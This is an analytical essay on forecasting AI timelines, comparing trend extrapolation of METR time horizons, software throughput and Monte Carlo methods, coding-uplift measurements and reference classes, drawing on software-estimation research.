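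Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the most accurate criticism. In 2022 he argued that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed and that transformative AI would need less computation, and his adjusted model gave a median of 2036. His best guess for algorithms was a doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or 54–70% a year, which was still far below Epoch AI's 200%. He also expected chips to improve more slowly than Cotra did, but later concluded that this was probably wrong.

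Hobbhahn also objected that the model treated its growth rates as single values, which made the final range too narrow. If Cotra had let algorithmic progress vary from 20% to 200% a year, the time needed for twelve orders of magnitude would have ranged from 13 to 23 years, even with every other input fixed.

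## Extending a trend, and whether the planning fallacy applies to it

The Biological Anchors forecast extended trends in AI inputs such as spending and computation. Other forecasters extend a trend in what AI can do, usually the time horizons that METR measures. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

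### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI agents more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically. It also works out how long a skilled person needs for each task. For each AI it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ time horizon)^β)

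β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When the human time equals the time horizon, the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which is shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% figure, so an AI with a four-hour time horizon completes one-hour tasks with 80% reliability.

An AI with a time horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

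A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### Human task times as the scale

For most tasks, METR hires people with about five years of relevant experience, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. If three people finish in 2, 3 and 12 hours, the task counts as 4.2 hours long, although the ordinary average is 5.7. A fourth person who gives up after 20 hours does not affect the figure. METR thinks its times are still too long for an expert who already knows the project, and compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee.

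For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it relies on expert estimates or on how long its testers took. An expert who guesses how long a task will take is making an ordinary software effort estimate. In the records that Shape of Code summarised, about a third of such estimates were wrong by more than a factor of two.

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the errors change with the length of the task. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every time horizon doubles too, so the trend reaches each horizon one doubling time early but keeps the same slope. But suppose the times are right for short tasks and 50% too high for long ones. If an AI's true time horizon rises from 4 to 16 hours in eight months, METR would measure a rise from 4 to 24 hours, and the measured doubling time would be 3.1 months instead of the true four.

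This matters because METR's longest tasks most often have guessed times, as Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The error could also go the other way, because software estimators tend to underestimate projects of more than 100 hours. If METR's experts do the same, the long tasks take longer than their labels indicate, and AI has improved faster than the trend shows.

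ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the uncertainty in human completion times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were more sensitive. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short and the measured growth too slow.

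The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI agents could do tasks of a few minutes in late 2023 and tasks of about an hour by March 2025, so the uneven scale may explain some of the rapid growth between those dates. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, Fithian found a nearly even relationship between human time and difficulty for AI, so the scale is a poor explanation for the growth since March 2025.

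Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more general objection that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, the way each extra degree on a thermometer means the same rise in temperature. A series that looks exponential on one scale can look straight or flattening on another, so two forecasters who choose different scales can fit the past equally well and disagree about the future.

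### Testing the forecast

To extend the trend, a forecaster calculates

future time horizon = current time horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

The best public model had a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025. For November 2026, twenty months later, the formula gives about 7 hours with a doubling time of 7 months, 22 hours with 4.5 months and 52 hours with 3.5 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's figures for that month, which put public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

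The original seven-month trend was much too slow. The closest of the three forecasts uses 4.5 months, which was also Lifland's median in AI 2027.

The comparison is rough because METR changed the test. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and by May it was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The 27 hours comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's two figures also don't fit a single trend line from March 2025. Growing from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months means doubling every 4.2 months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have produced 47 hours.

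The forecaster had to judge how far back to look when choosing a doubling time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (Greenblatt, August 2025) gave three doubling times for the same series: about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Over the twenty months to November 2026, one hour grows to 23, 10 and 7 hours respectively at those rates.

Later data did not settle whether to use a long or a short window. When METR (2026) introduced an enlarged set of tasks in January, the trend from 2019 onwards still had a doubling time of 196 days. A commentary on the same update, *METR Time Horizons*, emphasised that growth had sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. A long window includes more models, so each has less influence. A short window makes sense if something has changed, and companies had begun to train models to reason at length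 in 2024. The short window was better this time, but the forecaster still has to judge whether such training will keep producing gains, because this cannot be determined from the fit.

Cotra made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra changed her guess to more than 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her first forecast, but this does not clearly show that she should have kept it, because she was predicting performance on tasks like METR's old ones, and the new tasks are harder.

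### Where the threshold goes

A forecaster who wants a date also has to choose a task length and a reliability level. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. AI would reach that length in about September 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, and in about June 2028 at seven. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds two doublings if β is 1, which would take another 7 or 14 months at those rates.

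The bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its agents perform in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help they completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models. The 50% time horizon on real research therefore seems to be about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. Closing a tenfold gap takes 3.3 doublings, or a year at the current pace.

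Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is far larger. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The index can compare models that took different tests, but its points have no everyday meaning, so forecasters convert them into time horizons. Naam's conversion put the 80% time horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on September 1. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models on both measures, the ratio was 33.

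Part of this gap probably comes from the conversion. METR's own figure in November was 27 hours at 50% reliability, and the 80% figure must be lower. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If a quarter of the requests in a real workplace are impossible or too vague, no AI can reach 80% across all the requests, however short they are.

A constant gap delays the date without changing the slope. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the converted index did. If this continues, forecasts that extend METR's trend will be increasingly wrong about real work. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish that the gap is growing, but they concern the work that forecasters want to predict.

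Very high thresholds, by contrast, may be easier to reach than they look. Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging task, but can divide a month-long project, and can nearly always divide one that takes years of labour. A project of many months may be a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks, so an AI that can do 80-hour tasks might be enough to complete projects of any size. One of her colleagues proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team needs (duration, in software estimation terms) instead of the hours one person needs (effort).

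### Changes to the test

A new set of tasks can change the slope of a trend as well as its level. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026. Seven AI systems had taken both METR's original test and its January 2026 replacement. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rose 1.2 times as steeply as the old ones, so each doubling on the old test corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If that held throughout, changing the test would by itself shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.8 months.

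The ratio is imprecise because it comes from only seven systems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. No such comparison seems to exist for the tasks behind the 27-hour figure, so it is hard to say how much of the latest acceleration comes from those tasks.

The audit also found little independent evidence to check the trend against. Of 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample, 52 came from METR's programme, so an error in METR's tasks or timings would affect all 52. Only seven of the 62 systems in the sample had both a measured time horizon and an estimate of training computation, because the companies whose models METR tests mostly keep their training computation secret. Forecasters therefore have very few cases from which to learn how a shortage of computation would affect time horizons.

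### Running out of inputs

A trend lasts only as long as whatever drives it. In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Erdil expected companies to keep enlarging their training runs for another five to ten years and then reach supply limits, with software progress slowing as well. *METR Time Horizons* forecast an earlier slowdown, in 2026 or 2027. Companies had recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and such spending can grow very fast only while it is a small part of the total.

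Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned this idea into a decomposition of METR's trend. They split an AI's time horizon into a part for the base model and a part for reasoning:

time horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Each part follows an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially at first, then slowing and levelling off. When several such curves start one after another, their product can look exponential for years, because a new one takes off as the last one flattens. If no new curve begins, the product stops growing once the existing curves level off. On this view, extending METR's trend means predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving as the gains from earlier ones level off.

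Ge and colleagues fitted the model to 15 leading AIs released up to November 2025. The base part had its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that the reasoning part would reach its inflection point in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off. They also fitted a single S-shaped curve, which had its inflection point in June 2025.

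The data since then contradict both curves. An S-shaped curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after the single curve's inflection point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so that curve levels off at about four and a half hours at most. METR had measured about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 before the paper was published. METR's seven-month trend was at about five hours in July 2026, and the reasoning part of the two-part model could roughly double after its inflection point, which suggests a limit of about ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the November figure is 27 hours.

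METR had warned about this kind of fit. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so when a series has not yet slowed down, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The single-curve fit also minimised errors in time instead of in its logarithm, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. A 20% error on a two-hour time horizon is 24 minutes, while overestimating a one-minute horizon by 100% is an error of only one minute.

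Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their general argument still holds, since the growth in 2026 could come from a third curve that they had no data to fit. But if a forecaster can add a curve whenever progress continues, the model does not predict when progress will stop. To predict that, the forecaster would have to estimate how often breakthroughs arrive, which is as hard as estimating when each missing advance on a list will arrive.

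There is better evidence that the fast trend is narrow. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, AIs designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

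### The dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil

In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra told Kokotajlo that his timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo suggested that they disagreed about the size of the correction, since Cotra and Erdil seemed to multiply the remaining time by some factor, whereas he would "add three years". Erdil agreed that he would multiply, for AI or any other subject, unless he had a strong reason specific to that subject not to.

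Doubling the wait and adding three years to it are similar corrections for short forecasts but very different ones for long forecasts. If a forecaster expects a milestone in three years, both give six years. If the forecaster expects it in 20 years, doubling gives 40 and adding three gives 23.

Kokotajlo's reason was that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, which affects people who forecast by imagining a series of steps but not people who extend a trend. Nobody halves the slope of a decades-long trend in computer chips because projects tend to run late. He thought that forecasts of early AGI mostly came from imagined steps and forecasts of later AGI mostly from trends, so only the early ones needed to be moved later. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. He found it very implausible that he should add 15 years.

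The software evidence supports his distinction. A measured trend, like a team's measured pace, already includes the effects of earlier failed experiments and late deliveries. The same evidence favours Erdil when there is a plan, because overruns are easier to compare as percentages than as fixed amounts.

Someone who halved the slope of METR's trend in March 2025 to allow for the planning fallacy would have used a doubling time of 14 months and expected a time horizon of less than 3 hours by November 2026. The unadjusted trend gave 7 hours, which was already too low. Forecasting from imagined steps did worse, and erred in the other direction. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got large training runs to work well. GPT-5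 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling every 4.5 months from one hour in March would have given 2 hours 10 minutes by August.

But hardly any forecast of an AI milestone consists only of a trend. The forecaster also has to decide which time horizon corresponds to the milestone and imagine how companies will get from a high score to useful work. The planning fallacy can affect these judgments. Kokotajlo admitted in the dialogue that he had made this mistake about AI companies. He had assumed that at least one of them would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI, and had underestimated the tedious work of making AI useful. He thought correcting for this pushed his forecast back by a few years.

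Erdil's long forecast also came from doubt about whether the trend leads to the milestone at all. He gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and find that Davidson's model of computation and AI progress had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra's 13 years. If it had not, he saw no clear path to AGI, and he gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote jobs would take more than 75 years. Halving the slope is a bad way to express this doubt, because it makes next year's forecast wrong even if the trend continues. A forecaster can instead keep the slope and give some probability to the trend breaking or measuring the wrong thing.

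### How their statements have turned out

Erdil described a typical future in some detail, and he and Kokotajlo later agreed on a statement about which their views would differ. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He expected that within four years AI could replace the engineers he would need for most of these experiments, while he designed them and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this would probably not happen within 15 years.

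| Statement from 2023 | Expected time | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil: AI may win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 5 years | Happened in July 2025, in under 2 years |
| Erdil: a single AI company may have revenue of about $30 billion a year | 10 years | OpenAI passed this rate within 3 years |
| Kokotajlo: AI can replace the engineers on most of his experiments | Within 4 years | Open until late 2027, probably close |
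| Erdil: AI cannot do this | For at least 15 years | Open, but looks wrong |

Both of Erdil's milestones arrived in about a third of the time he had allowed. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $40 billion a year. Simple extrapolation did much better on this question. In early 2025, a reader commenting on the dialogue started from OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $4 billion, assumed it would keep tripling each year, and expected about $30 billion in 2026.

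These results count against Erdil's dates more than against his doubts about AI replacing people across the economy. He expected AI to become valuable and win mathematics prizes without being able to do that, and it still can't. When he shortened his median from 40 years to 30, he said that AI had become better at reasoning and more useful than he expected, but that its ability to stay coherent and act independently over long periods had improved only about as fast as before.

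Kokotajlo's record is better but incomplete. He also sketched a six-stage scenario ending in superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. He later said it was a thought experiment, about a year faster than his median, and that events had roughly reached its fourth stage a few months late. The final stage has not happened. His median for AI that can do 99% of remote jobs is late 2027, and agents that fail at half of the research tasks lasting a few hours are still far from that.

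The statement about engineers requires much less, because Kokotajlo would still direct the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is close to the help Kokotajlo had in mind. Whether it would be enough for most of his experiments depends on how often the agents fail in ways that someone who doesn't write code could not notice or fix.

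## Throughput, from finished work items to coding uplift

METR measures time horizons on test tasks, so a forecaster has to judge how the results relate to real work. A throughput forecast avoids this step because it counts the work itself. Where a software team would use its weekly count of finished work items, AI forecasters have tried counting research discoveries and tracking how much AI speeds up programmers.

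### Resampling past weeks

The team with 40 items left on its billing release has been finishing one a week on average. Suppose its counts for the last ten weeks were 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 and 1. A program picks one of these ten numbers at random, subtracts it from 40, and keeps picking from the same ten and subtracting until no items are left. The number of picks is one possible duration in weeks. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, the program repeats this process thousands of times and sorts the resulting durations.

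With these counts, about one run in ten finishes by week 33, half finish by week 40 and nine in ten finish by week 48. A team that wants to be 90% sure would promise to finish by week 48.

That promise still understates the uncertainty, because the program treats the last ten weeks as an exact measure of the team's long-run pace. The weekly counts have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the standard error of their average is 0.89 ÷ √10, or 0.28 items a week. A team with a long-run pace of only 0.72 items a week could easily have produced the same ten counts, and that team would need 56 weeks. Forty weeks of similar counts would halve the standard error.

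### How well counting predicts

The best data come from Miranda, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *An analysis of Monte Carlo simulations for forecasting software projects*. They resampled the times between finished items instead of weekly counts, which is nearly equivalent. Across ten projects, the forecasts of delivery dates had a mean error of 32%. The forecasts were more accurate when they used at least 20 past items.

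The dissertation behind the study, Miranda's *Lean Forecasting In Software Projects* (2020), lists the ten forecasts. The 32% seems to be the average error across every item. Forecasts for the last item, the one a client cares about, missed by only about 10% on average. Eight of the ten delivery dates fell inside the 95% ranges, so the ranges were probably somewhat too narrow, as in the billing example.

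Forecasts for single items were nearly useless. One item was forecast to take more than a day and took 19 minutes. Such errors partly cancel when a forecast covers dozens of items.

However, the program discarded every gap of more than three days from both the history and the outcomes to be predicted. A project that stalled for a month while waiting for a client would show no delay. The test therefore covers how fast teams work outside those gaps, and real calendar dates would be harder to predict.

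Miranda and colleagues also compared resampling with the developers' own estimates of effort. The mean error was 20% for resampling and 134% for the developers. An estimate that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, so some of the developers' estimates must have been more than twice the recorded effort. The way effort was recorded may explain part of this error. The code printed in the dissertation counts at most eight hours of work per item, however many days the item took. If the published comparison used that code, sensible estimates for long items would have looked far too high. The comparison also covered only five sets of items.

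Many teams score each item in story points, a rough measure of relative size, and forecast from the points they finish. Vasco Duarte, a prominent advocate of working without estimates, compared this method with forecasting from the number of items finished in *a better way to predict project release* (2012). After five work periods, the forecast from points overestimated the work the project delivered by 13%, and the forecast from item counts underestimated it by 4%. This result comes from one project, though Duarte was collecting data on more than 20.

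The other support for counting comes mostly from practitioners describing their own teams. *Throughput*, a chapter from a practitioners' book on team metrics, describes a team whose one-point items took two to ten days and whose three-point items took six to 18. It also lists several consultants and companies who found that counts predicted as well as points. It plausibly attributes this to items spending much of their time waiting for a tester or a release, and to interruptions delaying small items as much as large ones. But one of the findings, a high correlation between points and counts, is weak evidence, because a team that finishes more items will nearly always finish more points, even if it assigned the points at random.

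### When the count can be trusted

The forecaster needs to know how much work is left. If the billing team finishes one item a week but discovers a new one every four weeks, the list shrinks by 0.75 items a week and takes 53 weeks to clear. If the team discovers new items as fast as it finishes old ones, the project never ends, even though its throughput looks healthy.

The remaining items should resemble the finished ones, though they don't all have to be the same size. A team that does the easy items first will forecast a date that is too early. *Throughput* recommends separate counts for different types of work, such as new features and support requests.

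Capacity also has to stay steady. Ten weeks of counts from a team of four are weak evidence of how much the same team will finish after two people leave.

McConnell argues in *17 Theses on Software Estimation (Expanded)* that projecting a completion date from past output is itself estimation, and "a really effective form" of it, although some advocates of counting finished items present it as an alternative. He points out that good estimates have always used data. He also notes that companies need estimates before a project starts, to decide whether to fund it and how many people to assign. At that point the team has no finished items to count.

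In *Monte Python Simulation*, North accepts resampling for predicting how many features a team will deliver, but objects to probabilities for a single project. He argues that because a project happens only once, "80% confidence" in its date means nothing. This goes too far, because someone who makes many forecasts can check whether their 80% ranges contain the outcome four times in five, even if every project is different. His more useful warning is that a simulation that starts from guesses still produces a precise-looking chart.

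### Counting research insights

The Median Group, a small research group, applied the same idea to AI in 2018. It listed major technical insights from the history of the field and built an interactive model that estimates when researchers will have found all the insights AGI requires. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the model's central assumption, that AI progress "relies on accumulating insights". Insights here are advances in understanding that improve AI without using more resources.

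According to Epoch AI, the Median Group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 design for neural networks that process sequences, and fitted a straight line to the count since 1945. The model's user then supplies a guess, or a probability distribution, for the fraction of the necessary insights that researchers have already found.

That guess decides almost everything. If insights have arrived at a steady pace since 1945, then

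years left = years so far × (1 − fraction found) ÷ fraction found

In 2018 the Median Group's list of insights covered 73 years. If researchers had found 90% of the insights by then, finding the rest at the same pace would take about 8 years. If they had found half, it would take another 73 years, and if they had found a tenth, 657. The length of the list doesn't change these estimates, because a longer list raises the pace and the number still to find in the same proportion. The group's historical research therefore shows whether the pace has been steady, but has little effect on the forecast date.

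Epoch AI reports a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, a 15% chance by 2100, and a median date after the year 3000. Under the formula, a median that late implies even odds that researchers had found less than about 7% of the insights they need. The list of past insights gives no more support for 7% than for 50% or 90%.

The other conditions for a throughput forecast fail too. The count gives every insight equal weight, and researchers may have found the easy ones first. Capacity has grown enormously as money and people have entered the field. When Epoch AI's staff compared five forecasting models, they gave this model 3% of the total weight and Biological Anchors 50%. The low weight seems right, since a team that does not know whether its list holds 45 items or 4,500 learns little from counting the ones it has finished.

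### Coding uplift

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, added a measure of programmers' output called coding uplift to its forecasting model. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 3 means they do in one day what would otherwise take three. The milestone the model forecasts is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

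Instead of relying on the unknown list of insights, this approach extrapolates the trend in the ratio of throughput with AI to throughput without it. This ratio has a more natural end point than time horizon does. Nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, but an AI that does all of a company's coding should make coding many times faster.

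The simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder:

months left = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028. The project's full model puts the target at 32 in the median case, which adds only three and a half months. The current uplift affects the date much more, and measurements of it disagree.

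### METR's two trials

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known test of AI's effect on programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one.

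Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before randomizing because counting output can mislead. A developer using AI may write wordier code, or split one change into three, and appear to finish more without doing more work. Field experiments that count output have reached conflicting results. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, some found no significant change in the number of code changes developers completed, and another found a significant increase.

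Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

METR (2025) considered it a more robust conclusion that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows programmers down. Many people drew the second conclusion, but the developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left less room for AI to help, and they used tools from early 2025.

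METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, pointed to a modest speed-up. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. These are uplifts of about 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.82) and 1.04 (1 ÷ 0.96). Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

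METR thinks these numbers are too low because the people and tasks that gain most from AI tended to drop out. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while their AI agents ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

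*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data to estimate how much this selection mattered. It found a speed-up of about 6% overall, and about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI. Even the adjusted figure is far from a doubling, though no adjustment can fully account for tasks that nobody submitted.

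### What programmers report

Surveys give much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

The two can differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a website that would take 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up anything else. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, but the researcher might never have bothered with the website. A company that wants faster AI research should care about the value of the work.

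METR found reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 or more, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could inspect had overstated their gains.

The highest figure Kokotajlo considered came from Anthropic, whose staff reported a geometric mean of 4 in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey and says it is unclear what the 4 means.

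Even accurate answers from individuals would not give the speed-up for the whole company. Suppose two engineers each do half of a project, one after the other. If AI makes one of them 16 times as fast and does nothing for the other, the geometric mean of their speed-ups is 4, but the project finishes only 1.9 times as fast. A reader made the general point in the discussion of *if mythos actually made anthropic employees 4x more* on the forum LessWrong. The essay's author agreed, but doubted that this was the main reason the company's overall acceleration was smaller.

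The table shows how the starting figure changes the forecast, with the target kept at 20. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys.

| Current uplift | Source | Months left, doubling every 5 months | Months left, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's trial, new developers | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2 | METR's trial, returning developers | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 15 |
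| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 | 9 |

At a five-month doubling time, the dates range from September 2027 to the spring of 2030. If the true uplift were 1 or less, which is within METR's confidence intervals, the formula would give no date because there would be no gain to double.

Timing explains part of the disagreement. METR's second trial measured the tools of late 2025, about nine months before the August forecast. If the gain doubles every five months, it would grow 3.5-fold in that time, from 0.2 to about 0.7, raising the uplift from 1.2 to about 1.7. That is much closer to Kokotajlo's 2, but the calculation assumes the growth rate that is in question. Kokotajlo also drew on a private estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the uplift at 1.7 for AI research and development labour as a whole. The figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

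### When a biased survey still gives the right growth rate

Kokotajlo took the growth rate mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, the AI Futures Project treated the rise as roughly a year of normal progress, which gives one doubling every 3.5 months.

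The forecasters accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this does not affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration has increased a lot. That holds if people exaggerate their gain by a constant factor. For example, if they always report three times their true gain, the true gain rose from 0.083 to 1, which is also a factor of 12. The doubling time is then still right, but the forecast starts from an uplift of 4 instead of 2, which makes it about eight months too early.

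A bias can also add a constant amount, which distorts the measured growth rate. Suppose people overstate their uplift by 0.2 whatever its true value. The true gain would then have risen from 0.05 to 2.8, a factor of 56, or 5.8 doublings. The survey would greatly understate this growth, because a fixed error is proportionally largest when the true gain is small.

METR's first trial fits the second pattern better, because multiplying a loss by a positive number can't turn it into a gain. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.8), but they were working 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19). Anthropic's series also begins at 1.25, so the true gain at its start could have been close to zero, in which case nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

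The error also doesn't always go in the same direction. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which developers wrote a small, self-contained program. They finished 56% faster but thought they had gained only about 35%. If the bias depends on the kind of work, it can change as engineers use AI for different tasks.

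If exaggeration grows over time, the surveys make growth look faster than it is. Each time the exaggeration doubles, it adds one false doubling to the series. Exaggeration could grow as better AI leads engineers to take on more tasks like the website, which inflate reported speed without adding much value. The surveys may also have changed. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had only 16 respondents, whose reported gains ranged from 30% to 700%.

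Kokotajlo's median doubling time of five months makes some allowance for this. He lengthened it partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. Over the year of normal progress, it gives about 2.5 doublings instead of 3.6, which has roughly the same effect as doubling the exaggeration.

METR's respondents implied even slower growth. They recalled an uplift in value of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 in March 2026 and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. On these figures, the gain (uplift minus 1) would have doubled about every seven months in the first year and would take about 20 months to double in the second. If the gain doubled every five months instead, an uplift of 2 in March 2026 would reach about 6.3 by March 2027. Many respondents are academics, and they were estimating value, so they could be right about their own work even if coding at AI companies speeds up much faster.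 METR wants to question the same people again, which would show whether the uplift they report in 2027 matches their prediction.

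## Choosing a reference class

A throughput forecast needs measurements of the work being forecast, and AI forecasters disagree about those measurements. A reference-class forecast instead uses data from other, finished work. Bent Flyvbjerg, who led several of the studies of IT overruns, presented the method's first practical use in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, with an emphasis on transport. He based the method on Kahneman and Tversky's outside view.

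### From finished cases to a forecast

The forecaster chooses a set of finished cases similar to the new one, lists their outcomes and decides where in that distribution the new case belongs. The outcomes can be durations or ratios of actual to estimated duration.

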